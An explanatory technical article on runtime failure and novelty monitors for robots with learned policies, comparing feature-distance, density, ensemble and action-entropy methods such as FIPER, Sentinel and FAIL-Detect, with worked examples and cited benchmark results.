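# How robots with learned policies detect that they have left their validated conditions

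## What it means for a robot to leave its validated conditions

A learned policy is a model, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations, and often a written instruction, into actions. Engineers train the policy instead of programming the robot's movements by hand. They most often use recordings of people steering the robot through a task, a method called imitation learning. Before release, the maker tests the policy in a limited range of surroundings, objects and tasks, and the results hold for that range. Outside these validated conditions, the robot may still work well, or it may drop things, collide with people or complete a job that nobody checked for safety. A runtime monitor is a component that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm when such trouble looks likely.

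A robot with good test scores still needs a way to detect that it has left its validated conditions. Developers usually split a single dataset into a training part and a test part (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*), so a high score is little evidence of how the robot will perform in a place that neither part contains. Even ordinary changes can cause failure. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. It lists clutter, different lighting, objects with a new appearance, a changed starting position of the robot and a reworded instruction as changes that can make a previously successful VLA fail.

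### How a policy acts, and how its errors grow

Most current policies work in a repeating cycle, which *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes in a general form. At time step *t*, the policy receives the last few observations, typically camera images and joint positions, and generates an action chunk, a short sequence of *H* future actions. The robot carries out the first *h* of them, takes new observations and plans again at step *t + h*. Many policies draw the chunk at random from a learned distribution, so the same image can lead to different movements. For example, the gripper may reach for a mug's handle on one attempt and its rim on the next, and both may be fine.

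The robot moves without correction between planning steps. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that these stretches last up to half a second or a second in leading systems, and that widely used policies see only the latest one or two camera frames. If a mug starts to slide just after the robot begins a chunk of planned actions, the robot can't respond until it next plans. In four simulated and two real tasks, they found that long uncorrected stretches help mainly because human demonstrators act on memory, which a policy with two frames lacks. When policies had a long enough history, those that replanned most often did best, so future designs may shorten the uncorrected stretches.

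A small mistake can also lead to larger ones. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard explanation. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step, measured on the states that the demonstrator visited. If every step were a fresh draw from those states, the policy would make *Tε* mistakes on average over a task of *T* steps. But a mistake can move the robot into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has no demonstration to imitate and may err at every remaining step. One early mistake can therefore lead to up to *T* mistakes, and because the first can happen at any of the *T* steps, the expected total can reach the order of *T²ε*. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected total would be 0.1 mistakes without this effect and could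 be as high as 10 with it.

This is a worst case, though some problems do behave that way. Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. With DAgger, mistakes grow only in proportion to *T* if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. The worst case is harsher for continuous actions such as joint movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look benign. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that executing actions in chunks and using exploration to widen the demonstrations can each prevent this, under different conditions.

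A robot can thus reach unfamiliar states either because the kitchen changes or because its own small errors lead it there, even if the kitchen stays the same.

### Four notions that are easily confused

A maker might validate a kitchen robot only for loading a dishwasher with mugs and plates. The written conditions allow ceramic mugs and plates of ordinary size in any colour, in a lit kitchen, with a clear camera lens, but the demonstrations happened to contain only white and blue mugs.

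**Outside the operational design domain.** The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed and validated to operate. A situation outside those conditions is out-of-domain, regardless of what the policy's training data contained. The term comes from automated driving, and BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives restrictions on environment, geography and time of day as examples. Aviation has also adopted it. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues allowed their test drone to fly at up to 100 metres but limited the domain of its person detector to between 20 and 50 metres. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), Leahy, Asgari and colleagues call for a broader version of the concept to cover homes,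 which vary in ways that roads do not.

**Out-of-distribution (OOD).** An input is OOD if it is statistically unlike the data used to train a model or calibrate a monitor. The operational design domain, by contrast, is defined by a written specification. No natural boundary separates OOD inputs from the rest, so someone has to choose where to draw it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38% as test photographs were brightened in three steps. At the 80% step, the photographs are plainly altered but the classifier still gets most of them right, so they could be counted either way.

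**Outside the model's scope.** Guérin and colleagues propose to drop the question of resemblance and ask where the model is right. Let *f* be the model and Ω an oracle that gives the correct answer for every input *x*. The scope of *f* is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

*D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }*

Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes but share the same in-distribution region, as the paper defines it. The paper's definition of scope is for classifiers and needs some loosening for a robot, since several actions may be equally good. A workable reading is that a policy leaves its scope when it chooses an action that a competent operator would reject.

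**Task failure.** Failure describes a whole rollout, which is one recorded attempt at a task from start to success, failure or time limit. A single bad action does not always cause failure, because the robot may recover.

Four cases show how these notions come apart.

| Case | Out-of-domain? | OOD? | Outside the model's scope? | Task failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An orange mug, which the robot loads without trouble | No, any colour is allowed | Yes | No | No |
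| A familiar white mug, which it grips badly and drops | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A request to microwave a sealed tin | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, if refusal is the right response | Not necessarily |
| A lens that slowly fogs with steam | Once the lens is no longer clear | Gradually | Once the policy misjudges positions | Perhaps, later |

The orange mug is a case of benign novelty, an unfamiliar situation that the policy still handles correctly. An OOD input can therefore occur without being out-of-domain, causing an error or ending in failure. With the white mug, an error and a failure occur even though nothing in view is unusual.

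An out-of-domain request, such as the one involving the tin, can still be in-distribution. A VLA may have learned from large collections of household recordings in which microwaves and tins are common, so both the image and the instruction may resemble its training data. If the robot puts the tin in, closes the door and presses start, it has completed the task as instructed, but the tin may burst. A seriously wrong action can therefore count as a nominal success.

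A robot can also leave its validated conditions without making an error. For example, it may neatly load a soup bowl even though soup bowls are outside those conditions. Nor does a failed task always mean that the policy made an error. A mug with a hidden crack may break in a well-chosen grip, even though a careful operator would have handled it the same way.

With the fogging lens, it is hard to say when the robot left its validated conditions, because each image looks almost exactly like the one before. The lens passes the written limit, the images become statistically unusual, and the policy starts to miss the rack, but these three events may happen minutes apart and in any order.

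### How often the notions diverge in practice

Guérin and colleagues measured the gap by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They combined three standard image collections with nine sets of OOD images each and ran two network designs on all of them, for 54 combinations in total. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could count how many of the classifier's errors a perfect detector would have stopped. Even when the OOD images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, so that every answer was bound to be wrong, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors were on images that were not OOD. With brightness changes, blur and deliberate attacks, the share was lower still, and the detector also rejected many correct answers. The study used still photographs, not robots in motion, but the same reasoning applies to robots, and no improvement in novelty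 detection will catch the dropped white mug.

The evidence for robot policies is thinner but points the same way. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested OpenVLA, a publicly released VLA, in simulation. It failed in 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, yet still succeeded 17 times with a black rectangle over part of the image. With shifted colours it had no failures in 100 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images. All runs used one random seed, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

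Römer and colleagues sorted rollouts from five tasks, two of them on real robots, by outcome and by whether the researchers had altered the scene. A useful monitor must give lower scores to altered scenes in which the policy succeeds than to familiar scenes in which it fails. One method they tested, which measures how far an image's features lie from clusters of familiar ones, raised an alarm in 76% of successful rollouts.

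### Competence of the whole system, or any departure?

Novelty and error are so loosely connected that it is not obvious which of them a monitor should look for. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that what matters is the competence of the whole robot. They consider uncertainty about one input a first step but not sufficient, because its effect depends on what the rest of the system does with it. In their example, a delivery drone's failure to detect an unfamiliar bird far away is unlikely to cause a collision, but failure to detect a nearby tree could. In the kitchen, a robot can ignore an unfamiliar fridge magnet but not an unfamiliar hand in the dishwasher rack, though a novelty score (a number that rises as an observation departs from familiar data) might be the same for both.

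A monitor can use sensors that the policy does not, or compare the policy's grasp with one computed by older geometric methods. If the two grasps agree for the orange mug, the robot has some reason to continue. The monitor also has to consider errors over time, since one misread image may do no harm but ten in a row could lead to a broken plate. An alarm is useful only if it triggers a safe response, and freezing may not be safe when the robot is holding a plate over the edge of the counter.

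The opposing view is that a robot should detect any departure from its validated conditions, harmful or not. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes close to this view in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. In one objective, EASA asks applicants to design systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution, because performance is guaranteed within that domain.

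There are good reasons for this view. The maker has evidence only for conditions inside the domain, and one success outside it doesn't show that the robot will succeed there again. Competence is also hard to observe. Guérin and colleagues can easily compute a model's scope because they have labelled images. A robot in a kitchen has no such labels, so a competence monitor can only estimate, using some body of data, and its estimates are liable to fail when conditions move away from that data. An engineer can test a written limit on lens clarity, and an inspector can read it. The tin example is perhaps the best argument, since a monitor that predicts only task success might rate the request as likely to go well.

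The weak point is the written domain. Torens and colleagues set their limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, which is reasonable but can be wrong. Leahy and colleagues distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose description of that envelope is wrong. If the maker of the kitchen robot had never thought of steam, the lens could have fogged while the robot was still within its written limits. Sinha and colleagues doubt that engineers can generally identify every aspect of the environment that affects a learned component.

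Neither view is enough alone, because a check for departures from validated conditions cannot catch the dropped white mug, and a prediction of task success may let the robot go ahead with the tin. Besides inputs, EASA has neighbouring objectives for monitoring the system's outputs and its confidence in them. The two views still conflict over the orange mug. If the maker's evidence covers only white and blue mugs, the robot is right to stop for it, but stopping is a nuisance if the aim is to load the dishwasher.

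### Scoring a monitor

Researchers usually judge monitors by how well their alarms match task failures. Suppose the kitchen robot makes nine attempts, and a monitor gives each a novelty score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score is above 0.5. Four attempts fail, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five succeed, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The robot was handling the familiar white mug in the failure that scored 0.3 and the orange mug in the success that scored 0.7.

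- The **detection rate**, also called the true positive rate, is the share of failures that raise an alarm. Here it is three out of four, or 75%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm, here one out of five, or 20%.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes left without an alarm: (75% + 80%) / 2 = 77.5%. Plain accuracy would mislead when failures are rare. If 95 of 100 attempts succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, yet its balanced accuracy is 50%.
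- **AUROC** is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four failures and five successes make 20 pairs. The failure scores higher in 17 of them, which gives 0.85.

The first three figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.25 flags the white mug and raises the detection rate to 100%, but it also doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%. AUROC stays at 0.85 because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Some methods make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. Conformal prediction, for example, sets it from calibration data with a stated error rate.

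A single summary figure doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. In one configuration, Römer and colleagues' monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, catching 91% of failures but raising a false alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to identify the steps shortly before a failure. Its AUROC, computed over single steps within failed attempts, was 0.972. That figure is optimistic because the classifier was fitted and evaluated on the same tasks, starting positions and seed. The classifier also raised more than three separate warnings per run on unaltered images, even with its threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from such runs.

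## Measuring how unfamiliar the robot's camera and depth images are

A robot can detect unfamiliar conditions by comparing its current camera images with images from successful runs. This method needs no examples of failure, which are difficult to collect and too varied to list in advance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors by whether they examine a model's input, its internal representation or its output. Rahman and colleagues describe an older input monitor for a mobile robot. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to check whether a camera image was close enough to the training data for the robot to rely on its collision-avoidance system. Monitors for today's learned policies mostly examine the internal representation.

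### Why monitors use features instead of pixels

The distance between two images' raw pixels mostly reflects camera position and lighting. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Nudging the camera changes nearly all of them without changing the task, while a mug sitting a centimetre too low in the gripper changes only a few, even though the robot may be about to drop it.

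An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. Training makes these features useful for a task such as recognising objects or choosing movements, so two photographs of a mug from slightly different angles usually have similar features. Römer and colleagues use the policy's own encoder for two reasons. The policy bases its actions on these features, so they expect anomalies in the features to be a better sign of failure than anomalies in the raw image. The encoder is also already trained, so the monitor can learn from a small set of successful rollouts.

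### Five ways to score a feature vector

In the formulas below, *z* is the feature vector of the current observation, and a higher score means that the observation is less familiar.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far *z* lies from the average of the familiar features, allowing for how those features vary together. If μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

*d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)*

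Suppose an encoder produced only two features, and these happened to match an object's width and height in centimetres. (Real features rarely have such a plain meaning.) Familiar mugs average 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall, so μ = (8, 10). Width and height each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3 because wider mugs tend to be taller:

*Σ = [4 3; 3 4], Σ⁻¹ = (1/7) [4 −3; −3 4]*

A large mug, 10 cm wide and 12 cm tall, differs from the mean by (2, 2). Its squared distance is (16 − 24 + 16)/7, or about 1.1. A deep soup bowl, 10 cm wide and 8 cm tall, differs by (2, −2), which gives (16 + 24 + 16)/7 = 8. In ordinary distance, both are 2.8 cm from the mean. The bowl scores higher because it is wide but not tall. If the familiar features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 56% of familiar mugs would score higher than the large mug, but only about 2% higher than the bowl.

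This formula treats the familiar data as a single oval cloud. If white and blue mugs form two separate clouds, a point halfway between them lies close to the mean and gets a low score, even though no familiar image is anywhere near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by averaging the distance to the *k* closest stored examples, *z₁* to *zₖ*:

*d(z) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖*

The price is that the monitor has to store the familiar features and search them at every step. A cheaper option combines principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the familiar features vary most, with k-means, which groups the shortened vectors into clusters. If *P* is the PCA projection and *cⱼ* are the cluster centres, the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

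*d(z) = minⱼ ‖P(z) − cⱼ‖*

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 64 centres. The weakness is that PCA drops directions in which familiar data barely vary, and an unfamiliar object may differ in those directions.

Random network distillation uses two neural networks. The target network *g* has random weights that never change. Engineers train the predictor network *f* to reproduce the target's output on familiar data, and the score is its error:

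*s(z) = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖*

The target's outputs follow no useful rule, so the predictor tends to match them only near the data used to train it. Researchers first used this method to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Römer and colleagues add up the scores over a short window because a policy can often handle one odd image but not several in a row.

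Xu and colleagues introduced a density score called logpZO. They train a network *f* to point from familiar observations towards random Gaussian noise. For an observation *z* and a noise vector *ε*, the network sees points on the straight line between them and learns the direction *ε − z*. At runtime, it takes a single step from the new observation, and the score is the squared length of the result:

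*ε̂ = z + f(z, 0), s(z) = ‖ε̂‖²*

A network that maps observations to a noise distribution should place familiar observations near the centre and may place unfamiliar ones far from it. The same kind of network can also estimate the density of the observation itself, but one term in that calculation is hard to estimate when there are thousands of features.

### FAIL-Detect: scores trained on successes only

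Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in FAIL-Detect. They trained the learned scores only on successful demonstrations and set the alarm thresholds using only successful rollouts. Some scores used the policy's planned actions, but logpZO and PCA with k-means used only observations, which combined image features with the robot's own state, such as its gripper position. Random network distillation used both observations and actions.

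In simulation, the robots placed a square nut on a peg, moved a can between bins, assembled a frame from several parts and passed a hammer from one arm to another. The researchers created unfamiliar conditions by raising the camera 10 cm partway through a rollout. They also ran two harder tasks on a real station with two Franka arms. In one, the arms folded a red towel twice and pushed it to the corner of the table. In the other, one arm set a fallen cup upright while the other wiped up the spill. To make the folding task unfamiliar, the researchers pulled the towel out of place after the first fold, or started with it crumpled next to a blue spatula. For the spill, they supplied a green towel, although the training data had only white and grey ones.

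The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. Because these figures average the best results, a maker who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

The hardware figure is also much less certain. The researchers tested up to 2,000 rollouts per setting in simulation but no more than 50 on the real arms. In one spill setting, the policy failed in 24 of 50 attempts, and a detection rate of 75% measured on so few failures has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The two-point gap between simulation and hardware is therefore weak evidence of how well the method transfers.

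In simulation, logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, random network distillation in 10 and PCA with k-means in only 3. On the real robot, logpZO was in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons, random network distillation in 8 and PCA with k-means in 7. The learned scores lost most of their lead over simple clustering there, though logpZO still came first more often than any other score.

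Sharp rises in logpZO often coincided with visible problems, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper, the arms dropping the hammer or a fold going wrong. However, Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes followed simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, more than the visual features. A gripper that loses its nut may close further than usual, which a position sensor can register without a camera. Some of these scores' success may therefore have little to do with vision.

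### VLA-FAIL: the same idea inside large policies

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to VLAs, using the features just before the network's last layer. The two VLAs it studies, π0.5 and X-VLA, generate actions by refining random noise. The noise also affects the features, so the same image can produce different features each time. *VLA-FAIL* removes this variation by always computing the monitored features from one fixed noise sample.

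Each planned action in a chunk has its own feature vector. The monitor stores a separate mean and covariance for each position *i* in the chunk and takes the largest distance:

*s = maxᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ (Σᵢ + λI)⁻¹ (zᵢ − μᵢ)*

The term λ*I* adds a tiny constant so that the matrix can always be inverted. The full VLA-FAIL system also raises an alarm when successive action chunks are inconsistent, but the results below are for the feature distance alone unless stated otherwise.

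The researchers ran each VLA about 80 times on each of six real tasks. They report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures, recall is another name for the detection rate, and the area summarises both over all thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores about the share of rollouts that fail. The feature distance ranged from 1.00 on a kitchen task with X-VLA to 0.58 on a cup task with π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues also computed two of the other scores from the same features. The averages over the six tasks were nearly the same:

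| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The choice of features made a bigger difference than the choice of formula. Random network distillation's average for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when the researchers computed its input features with varying noise. The Mahalanobis result for X-VLA on the kitchen task fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when they used one mean and covariance for all positions in the chunk. A maker with limited time would probably gain more from choosing better features than from using a more elaborate formula.

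A score that ranks rollouts well can still miss most failures once a threshold is set. Seligmann and colleagues set thresholds from 20 successful rollouts per task. The feature distance caught every X-VLA failure on the kitchen task, but only 1% of π0.5's failures on the same task and 3% on a block task. They attribute the misses to the small calibration set, in which a single unusual success can push the threshold above the scores of most failures.

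Even the complete system can miss a failure if both the features and the actions look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops halfway or does not follow its instruction.

### The orange mug and the dropped mug

If the kitchen robot's encoder represents colour, the orange mug will lie outside the familiar features, and the monitor may raise a false alarm.

The green towel in Xu and colleagues' spill task is a real example similar to the orange mug. One policy completed the task with it in 26 of 50 attempts and another in 38 of 50. Yet when the researchers calibrated thresholds only on familiar scenes, most scores did worse in altered scenes, and in some cases almost every successful rollout triggered an alarm. Xu and colleagues argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That is a reasonable defence of alarms for clumsy wipes, but it doesn't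 justify an alarm when the robot loads an orange mug smoothly.

With the white mug, the danger is a missed alarm, since a grip that is slightly too low may hardly change the features. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) reports a similar miss on a real arm reaching for a door handle. Its detector measured ordinary distance between features and was trained on 3,700 images, with a threshold chosen on another 692 labelled ones. It correctly flagged a hand that temporarily got in the way but missed the gripper's collision with the handle. A likely reason is that a gripper hitting a handle looks much like one about to grasp it.

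The score may well rise after the white mug falls, as it did when the simulated robot lost the nut, but by then the mug may be broken. Force sensors could give a clearer sign of a bad grip or a collision. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) used time series such as force and torque readings to detect misaligned parts and blocked targets. They achieved an AUROC above 0.96 for failures in cabling and screwing tasks.

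Recent video-based methods have not solved the problem either. *RoboVAD* (2026) is a benchmark of robot-arm videos with 1,570 marked anomalies. None of the methods tested on it, whether or not they were trained with examples of anomalies, reached 70% frame-by-frame area under the curve when both the task and the type of anomaly were new.

### Do policy features ignore harmless change?

Defenders of feature scores can reply that the orange mug is a problem only if the encoder was trained separately from the policy. Training them together does little to make the encoder represent anything that doesn't affect the robot's movements. If colour makes no difference to the grip, orange and white mugs should have nearly the same features, and only a change that affects the movements should raise the score.

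Some evidence supports this. Seligmann and colleagues got clearly better results when they removed irrelevant noise from the features. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, plotted features from simulated rollouts and found that failures from different tasks gathered in the same region. In one rollout, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot, which suggests that policy features can reflect a dropped object. However, *SAFE* trained its detector on recorded failures as well as successes, and found that random network distillation and logpZO overfitted to the training tasks.

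Policy features can still reflect harmless changes. Xu and colleagues trained their image encoders together with the policies, yet their monitors still raised many false alarms in altered scenes. A possible explanation from Seligmann and colleagues is that features before the last layer still contain values that the last layer learns to discard when it computes the action, so two images can have different features but lead to the same movement. Römer and colleagues limit false alarms by also requiring high uncertainty about the next actions.

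The reasoning is also flawed, because demonstrations with only white and blue mugs don't train the encoder to ignore orange. Nor do they train it to represent things that never mattered in the demonstrations but could matter later. If no demonstration included a hand in the dishwasher rack, the encoder might give a hand much the same features as a plate, and a monitor using those features could miss it. On the available evidence, policy features seem to reduce false alarms from harmless changes, at some risk of hiding a harmful one.

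*RC-NF* (2026) uses SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video, instead of the policy's encoder, and turns the outlines into sets of points. A density model called a normalizing flow then scores how unusual the points are. This should make the monitor less sensitive to colour and background, but it depends on SAM2 outlining the right objects.

### Depth images

Another way to ignore colour is to use a depth sensor, which doesn't record it. Each pixel in a depth image gives the distance to the nearest surface, so an orange mug and a white mug of the same shape should look almost identical, while a soup bowl should look different. However, shiny and transparent objects often leave gaps in the image, so a clean drinking glass might look stranger than a broken mug.

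All five formulas could be applied to features from depth images, but there is little published evidence on how well that works for robots with learned policies. In the closest work, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in simulation to grasp mugs from overhead depth images, then tested it on a real Franka arm with mugs spread over a wider area and with bowls.

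Their detector compares the robot's results in the new conditions with a statistical limit on its expected failure rate in the training conditions, which was 10% for this policy. It doesn't score the depth images. It raises an alarm if the robot fails more often than chance would likely explain. On the real arm, it needed only three attempts with bowls, but with mugs it raised an alarm only when their positions ranged over half a metre. The method is designed to ignore an orange mug that the robot can handle, but it has to observe failures before it raises an alarm, which may be acceptable when a gripper misses a bowl but not when a robot might hit someone.

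Farid and colleagues also simulated a drone that used depth images to avoid obstacles, and compared their detector with two standard scores based on the policy's output. The standard scores raised alarms for changes that did not affect the drone's performance, so using depth images, which contain no colour, was not enough to prevent alarms over harmless changes.

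## Measuring how uncertain the policy is about its next actions

A novelty score depends on what the robot sees, so it can trigger an alarm over an orange mug that the policy handles well. Other monitors examine the actions that the policy proposes. If the proposed movements for the orange mug are all similar, that is some reason to let the robot continue. Widely varying movements may be a reason to stop it, although they can also occur when nothing is wrong.

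### Two kinds of uncertainty

A monitor for unfamiliar conditions mainly needs to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which relevant new demonstrations reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as demonstrators choosing different routes, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a plate past a vase. Half of the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of the vase and half pass 10 cm to the right. A policy that has learned this well proposes −10 or +10 cm with equal probability, which gives a variance of 100 cm². A confused policy might propose every position between −10 and +10 cm with equal probability, including ones that hit the vase. Its variance is only about 33 cm², so a monitor based on variance would rate the good policy as three times as uncertain as the confused one.

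Entropy avoids this mistake because it depends on how many options the proposals cover, not on how far apart they are. If the range is split into ten bins and *p* is the share of proposals in each, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The good policy's proposals fall evenly into two bins, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while the confused policy's proposals fall evenly into all ten, which gives 3.3 bits.

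Even so, the entropy of a single policy can't reveal everything the policy has failed to learn. Imagine that an unfamiliar object replaces the vase, and that two policies trained on the same data respond differently: one always passes left and the other always passes right. Each has an entropy of zero and looks certain, but their disagreement shows that the data did not settle the matter. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use a standard formula that captures this:

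*epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the combined proposals − average entropy of each policy*

For the unfamiliar object, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the vase, each policy passes left with probability 0.5, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

### Disagreement among several policies

The oldest of these monitors for imitation learning train several policies and measure how much they disagree. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, did this to decide when a half-trained policy could safely act in place of an expert. *CubeDAgger* (2025) sets out the rule. If *K* policies propose actions *a₁* to *a_K* with mean *ā*, their disagreement is

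*σ = √( (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² )*

The policy may act only if *ā* is close to the expert's action and *σ* is below a threshold. A robot working alone has no expert to compare with, so it can use only the second condition. Menda and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on an inverted pendulum and a running robot.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot also asked for human help when its estimated chance of completing the task was low. With help available, it succeeded in every attempt at a physical cable-routing task, though that result reflects the robot and the human together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method is limited by the quality of its two estimates.

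Simple disagreement between policies is a less reliable measure of uncertainty when the policies sample their actions at random. Two identical policies can produce different routes past the vase because one happened to sample a route to the left. Training several large policies also takes a lot of compute, so researchers looked for signs of uncertainty in a single policy.

### Sentinel: comparing successive plans

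Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel from two checks. The first, STAC, tests whether a policy's successive plans are consistent:

1. The monitor samples a batch of action chunks from the policy.
2. The robot executes the first few actions of one chunk, and the monitor samples a new batch.
3. Both batches contain proposals for some of the same future moments. The monitor computes a statistical distance between the two sets of proposals.
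4. It adds this distance to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful rollouts.

In the chair-pushing task described below, each chunk has 16 actions and the robot executes four before planning again, so successive chunks overlap for 12 actions. STAC compares whole batches, so a mixture of left and right routes does not raise an alarm as long as the mixture stays similar from one batch to the next.

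The second check detects when a policy acts consistently but makes no progress on the task. A vision-language model receives a video of the attempt so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. The video is essential, since the model classed every rollout in a simulated box-closing task as a failure when it received only a single image.

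In that simulated task, STAC caught 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 6%, while the variance of the policy's output caught 26%. On hardware, Agia and colleagues tested the detectors on ten successful and ten failed rollouts of a mobile robot pushing a chair. Output variance caught six failures, STAC eight, the vision-language model nine and the full Sentinel system all ten. The vision-language model raised no false alarms and the others raised one each. These are too few rollouts to rank the methods reliably.

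STAC is less reliable when the robot has several good routes. Before the arm reaches the vase, half of the proposals pass left and half pass right. Once it has moved slightly left, nearly all of them pass left. The two batches differ sharply, although the robot has only committed to a route. Römer and colleagues found that STAC performed poorly in tasks with such choices, and in a simulated sorting task it caught only 9% of failures. STAC's results also vary widely with VLAs. In three settings with X-VLA, Seligmann and colleagues measured balanced accuracies from 0.42 to 0.99 for STAC, compared with 0.70 to 0.95 for the entropy score described next.

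### FIPER: action entropy combined with novelty

Römer and colleagues' 2025 monitor, FIPER, measures entropy over the gripper's planned positions. It samples between 30 and 256 action chunks, depending on the task, and divides space into small cells. If *p_{i,c}* is the share of samples that put the gripper in cell *c* at future step *i*, the action-chunk entropy is

*s = Σᵢ ( −Σ_c p_{i,c} log₂ p_{i,c} )*

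Computing the entropy separately for each step keeps the number of samples needed manageable, because a histogram of entire chunks would have far too many cells to fill. However, the resulting score does not reflect how positions at different steps join into a path.

FIPER combines this score with a novelty score from random network distillation and raises an alarm only if each score, summed over a recent window, exceeds its threshold. The orange mug might have a high novelty score, but the robot continues if the proposed grips are consistent.

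Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, the robot sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. On hardware, a Franka arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. They calibrated the monitor on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task but only ten for each real one, and tested it on 300 to 800 rollouts per simulated task and 20 per real task. To cause failures, they varied conditions such as block sizes, the chair's starting position and the rope's orientation. Turning the rope about its own axis changed how it bent, a difference that no monitor could have detected from the first image.

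The balanced accuracies were as follows.

| Task | FIPER | Entropy alone | Novelty alone | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (simulated) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Stacking (simulated) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| T-shaped object (simulated) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel (hardware) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Chair (hardware) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

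FIPER had the best average, but in simulation it was hardly better than entropy alone. Most of its lead comes from the chair task, which had only 20 rollouts. The researchers also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same five tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

An ablation, which changes one part of a system at a time, shows how much the detector's performance depends on requiring both signals. The table below gives the detection rate first, then the share of successful rollouts that raised no alarm.

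| Threshold | Both signals required | Either signal sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Simple time-varying threshold | 91% / 65% | 100% / 5% |
| Conformal band | 72% / 84% | 98% / 18% |
| Conformal constant | 59% / 87% | 93% / 43% |

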